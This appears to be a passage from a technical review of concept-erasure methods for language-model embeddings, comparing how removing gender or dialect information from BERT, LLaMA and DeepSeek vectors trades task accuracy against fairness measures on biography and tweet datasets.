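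One can estimate the required loss for biographies similarly. With several professions, a classifier's error in each group is at least the total variation distance between the distributions of true and predicted professions. Saillenfest and Lemberger report that a classifier trained on unmodified BERT vectors predicts professions for men and women at rates that differ by 0.57 in total. If the true rates differ by the same amount, their total variation distance is half that, 0.285. Women account for 46.5% of the biographies, so full erasure would imply an error of at least 13%. Accuracy could then be at most 87%, which is above the 80% that classifiers reach before erasure.

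Erasure must still change some predictions, but not many. An eraser trained with profession labels could predict each person's profession, change enough of the women's predictions that each profession is predicted at the same rate for women as for men, and output only the resulting profession. This would change about 13% of all predictions and leave accuracy at 66% or higher. The eraser would need each person's gender, which a probe can predict almost perfectly from the original vector.

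The resulting representation would be useless for any other task, but it gives a standard for comparison. FaRM, KRaM and unsupervised Obliviator left profession accuracy between 51% and 56%. At least ten percentage points of their losses therefore came from the methods or from the lack of profession labels, not from the independence requirement.

### Erasure on skewed data

Akbari and colleagues measured the effect of skew by running unsupervised Obliviator on tweets encoded by DeepMoji. They varied the share of African-American English among the happy tweets from 50% to 80% and gave Standard American English the same share of the sad ones. The table shows sentiment accuracy at successive stages of erasure. Its last row gives the highest accuracy possible under independence if the test tweets have the same skew and the two sentiments are equally common.

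| Race accuracy | 50% split | 60% split | 70% split | 80% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |
| Ceiling with equally skewed test data | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Lowering race-prediction accuracy to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy by less than one point on balanced data but by almost 15 points at the 80% split. Akbari and colleagues do not state whether they also skewed the test tweets, so it is unclear whether the ceiling applies.

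The results suggest that the test tweets were not skewed like the training tweets. Before erasure, accuracy fell as the skew increased. On equally skewed test tweets it should have risen, because dialect would have helped to predict sentiment. The fairness figures also suggest that the test data was balanced. At the 80% split, the classifier's prediction rates for the two dialects differed by 0.375, and its true-positive rates differed by 0.382. These two gaps should be close on balanced test data. On skewed test data, the dialects would also differ in their actual sentiment, which would raise the gap in prediction rates to about 0.5.

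If the test tweets were balanced, a perfect classifier would satisfy parity on them, and the 70% ceiling would not apply. The loss would then come from the training sample, in which sentiment is evidence of dialect, so an eraser that minimises dependence also has to remove sentiment information. Akbari and colleagues describe this as a biased estimate of HSIC, but the estimate can be accurate for the sample and still be wrong for the population it is supposed to represent.

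Even with this sample, most of the loss was avoidable. If a classifier is 75% accurate for every combination of dialect and sentiment, it labels 65% of the African-American English tweets in the skewed sample as happy, but 35% of the Standard American English tweets. Changing 46% of its "sad" labels for Standard American English tweets to "happy" makes the two rates equal. On balanced test tweets, the altered classifier is still 69% accurate, 11 points above Obliviator's result.

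Zhao and Gordon suggest weighting the training examples so that both groups have the same rate of Y. At the 80% split, each tweet from the rare combinations gets four times the weight of the others. The weighting suits a sample that is more skewed than the population. If the population is just as skewed, a probe could still infer the dialect from the sentiment, as it can under conditional independence.

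### A simulation with a known overlap

In real text, nobody knows exactly which useful information overlaps with the concept. Simai and colleagues therefore tested their conditional autoencoder on artificial data in which they controlled the overlap. Each example starts from three independent normal numbers, T₁, T₂ and T₃. The concept depends on only one of them, through the score

αT₁ + √(1 − α²) · ε,

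where ε is independent noise. The quartile of the score gives one of four concept values. At α = 0 the concept is unrelated to T₁, and at α = 1 it is completely determined by T₁. A fixed function turns the three numbers and the concept into a vector with 16 coordinates, from which one can recover all of them.

Simai and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of nine values of α. At every α, a probe's accuracy at predicting the concept from Z stayed near the 25% chance level, and probes could recover T₂ and T₃ almost perfectly. Only information about T₁ declined. The decline was gradual, and most of the information remained up to α = 0.5.

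Some of this decline was unavoidable. If Z and S are independent, the best predictions of T₁ from each of them are uncorrelated, so they explain separate parts of its variance. The quartile explains 86% of the variance of the score and therefore 0.86α² of the variance of T₁. Z can explain at most the remainder, which is about 78% at α = 0.5 and 14% at α = 1.

Converting a vector to another concept value also became less accurate. The squared error rose from 0.011 at α = 0 to 0.206 at α = 1, compared with about 1.5 when the vector was left unchanged.

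The autoencoder thus lost only the information that conflicted with independence. But the simulation has only three useful numbers, and the code can hold four. Text vectors contain far more information, so an eraser may also lose information unrelated to the concept.

### Task labels and fine-tuning

Task labels reduce the avoidable loss by identifying which information to keep. Akbari and colleagues found that supervised Obliviator removed race from frozen BERT vectors on DIAL-Mention with little loss of mention accuracy, while unsupervised erasure lost noticeably more.

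On frozen BERT vectors of biographies, labels made less difference. Akbari and colleagues suggest that distinctions among 28 professions account for much of the variation in the vectors, so a reward for preserving X also preserves them. Whether a tweet mentions another user is a single yes-or-no distinction, which such a reward can easily fail to preserve. On the biographies, labels helped more as erasure progressed, possibly because profession information became less prominent in the vectors that the unsupervised reward uses.

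Fine-tuning BERT on the task before erasure can partly replace the use of task labels during erasure. It makes the task information more prominent in X, so even an unsupervised eraser is more likely to keep it. This worked well on DIAL-Mention, but on biographies it helped only up to a point, after which supervised erasure preserved much more. Both approaches need task labels, so neither helps someone who must release vectors before knowing how others will use them.

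### Does the trade-off reflect the model or the world?

The choice of language model also affects the loss. On biographies, Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator's trade-off was about the same for GPT-2 as for BERT, but better for LLaMA and DeepSeek, with the largest improvement in supervised erasure on DeepSeek vectors. They conclude that the trade-off is "a diagnostic of the specific model's learned dependencies" and not necessarily of a real-world link.

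The comparison supports part of this conclusion. All four models encoded the same biographies, so differences between men's and women's jobs cannot explain why the curves differ. The way the researchers built the vectors probably doesn't fully explain it either. They took BERT's vector from a single position and averaged the other models' vectors over all positions, but GPT-2's results resembled BERT's.

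However, no model can avoid the loss caused by the correlation between profession and the erased concept. By the estimate above, full erasure would lower accuracy to about 87% even if a representation identified every profession perfectly. The unavoidable loss can therefore be larger for a better model, because more of its original predictions are correct.

Erasure also did not achieve full independence on DeepSeek. In Akbari and colleagues' fairness test, a classifier trained on the erased vectors still predicted professions for men and women at rates that differed by 0.34 in total, down from 0.57. Removing the remaining difference could reduce accuracy further.

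Simai and colleagues report accuracy before erasure for both BERT and DeepSeek, which allows another check. The autoencoder lowered profession accuracy by about 6.5 points on BERT and 8.5 points on DeepSeek, with gender accuracy at 56% and 57%, respectively. DeepSeek finished with higher profession accuracy only because it had started higher. In the same test, supervised Obliviator lost more on BERT than on DeepSeek, about 19 points compared with 15. The loss therefore depends on how well the eraser suits the vectors, and one eraser's trade-off curve cannot show how closely gender and profession are linked in a model's vectors.

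### What the loss buys

Researchers usually measure the benefit of erasure by training a task classifier on the erased vectors and comparing its behaviour across groups. The table gives results for classifiers that predict professions from BERT vectors. The difference in prediction rates between men and women is summed over all professions, while the true-positive gap is a root mean square across professions. The correlation is between each profession's true-positive gap and its share of women. The LEOPARD rows use the cascaded version, which applies LEACE first.

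| Eraser | Profession accuracy | Difference in prediction rates | True-positive gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 0.57 | 0.156 | 0.84 |
| LEOPARD, r = 350 | 72.7% | 0.43 | 0.104 | 0.27 |
| LEOPARD, r = 250 | 70.1% | 0.40 | 0.106 | 0.13 |
| LEOPARD, r = 50 | 54.1% | 0.29 | 0.082 | 0.01 |
| FaRM | 55.6% | 0.33 | 0.073 | 0.31 |
| KRaM | 51.4% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 0.09 |
| Obliviator | not given | 0.41 | 0.046 | not given |

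With 250 dimensions, Saillenfest and Lemberger removed most of the correlation, but accuracy fell by about nine points. Deleting gendered words from the text had lowered a similar correlation only slightly. Reducing the rank to 50 lowered accuracy by another 16 points. A probe could then predict gender less than one point above chance, but prediction rates still differed by 0.29. Differences in prediction rates can therefore reveal dependence that is barely visible in a probe's accuracy.

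Obliviator reduced the true-positive gap by 70% but the difference in prediction rates by only 28%. This is surprising for a method that aims at independence, which guarantees equal prediction rates but not equal true-positive rates. Full independence can even create a true-positive gap. In the 80/20 example with q = 50%, the best classifier recognises every happy tweet in Standard American English but only 62.5% of those in African-American English. Saillenfest and Lemberger caution that the true-positive gap can be a poor measure of fairness when the concept and the task label are strongly correlated.

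Overall error rates need not become equal either. In Zhao and Gordon's census experiment, the strongest adversary reduced the difference between men's and women's error rates only from 0.115 to 0.112.

On tweets, improving fairness often reduced task accuracy less. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's test on balanced DIAL data, KRaM lowered the difference in prediction rates, summed over both sentiments, from 0.258 to 0.039, and the true-positive gap from 0.150 to 0.066. Sentiment accuracy fell by two points. LEOPARD without the LEACE step lowered the two gaps further, to 0.022 and 0.042, but sentiment accuracy fell by eight points. On DIAL-Mention, Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator lowered the true-positive gap from 0.211 to 0.042.

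Simai and colleagues report the conditional autoencoder's fairness after erasure only on DIAL-Sentiment. On BERT vectors, reducing the true-positive gap from about 0.095 to 0.04 lowered sentiment accuracy from about 71% to 70%. Where prediction rates differed by about 0.03 on average, the autoencoder kept about 69% accuracy on BERT vectors, while unsupervised Obliviator kept only about 61% even on DeepSeek vectors.

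More erasure does not always make predictions fairer. At the 80% split of the skewed tweets, Obliviator had reduced the average difference in prediction rates from 0.375 to 0.020 by the time the probe's race accuracy reached 65%. Further erasure, which brought race accuracy down to 55%, lowered sentiment accuracy by six points and raised the difference to 0.067. The difference also rose at the 60% split, from 0.033 to 0.060, but fell at the 70% split, from 0.085 to 0.065. Someone who only needs equal prediction rates on a known task should therefore measure them at each stage of erasure, because the best stopping point may come well before the probe's accuracy falls to chance.
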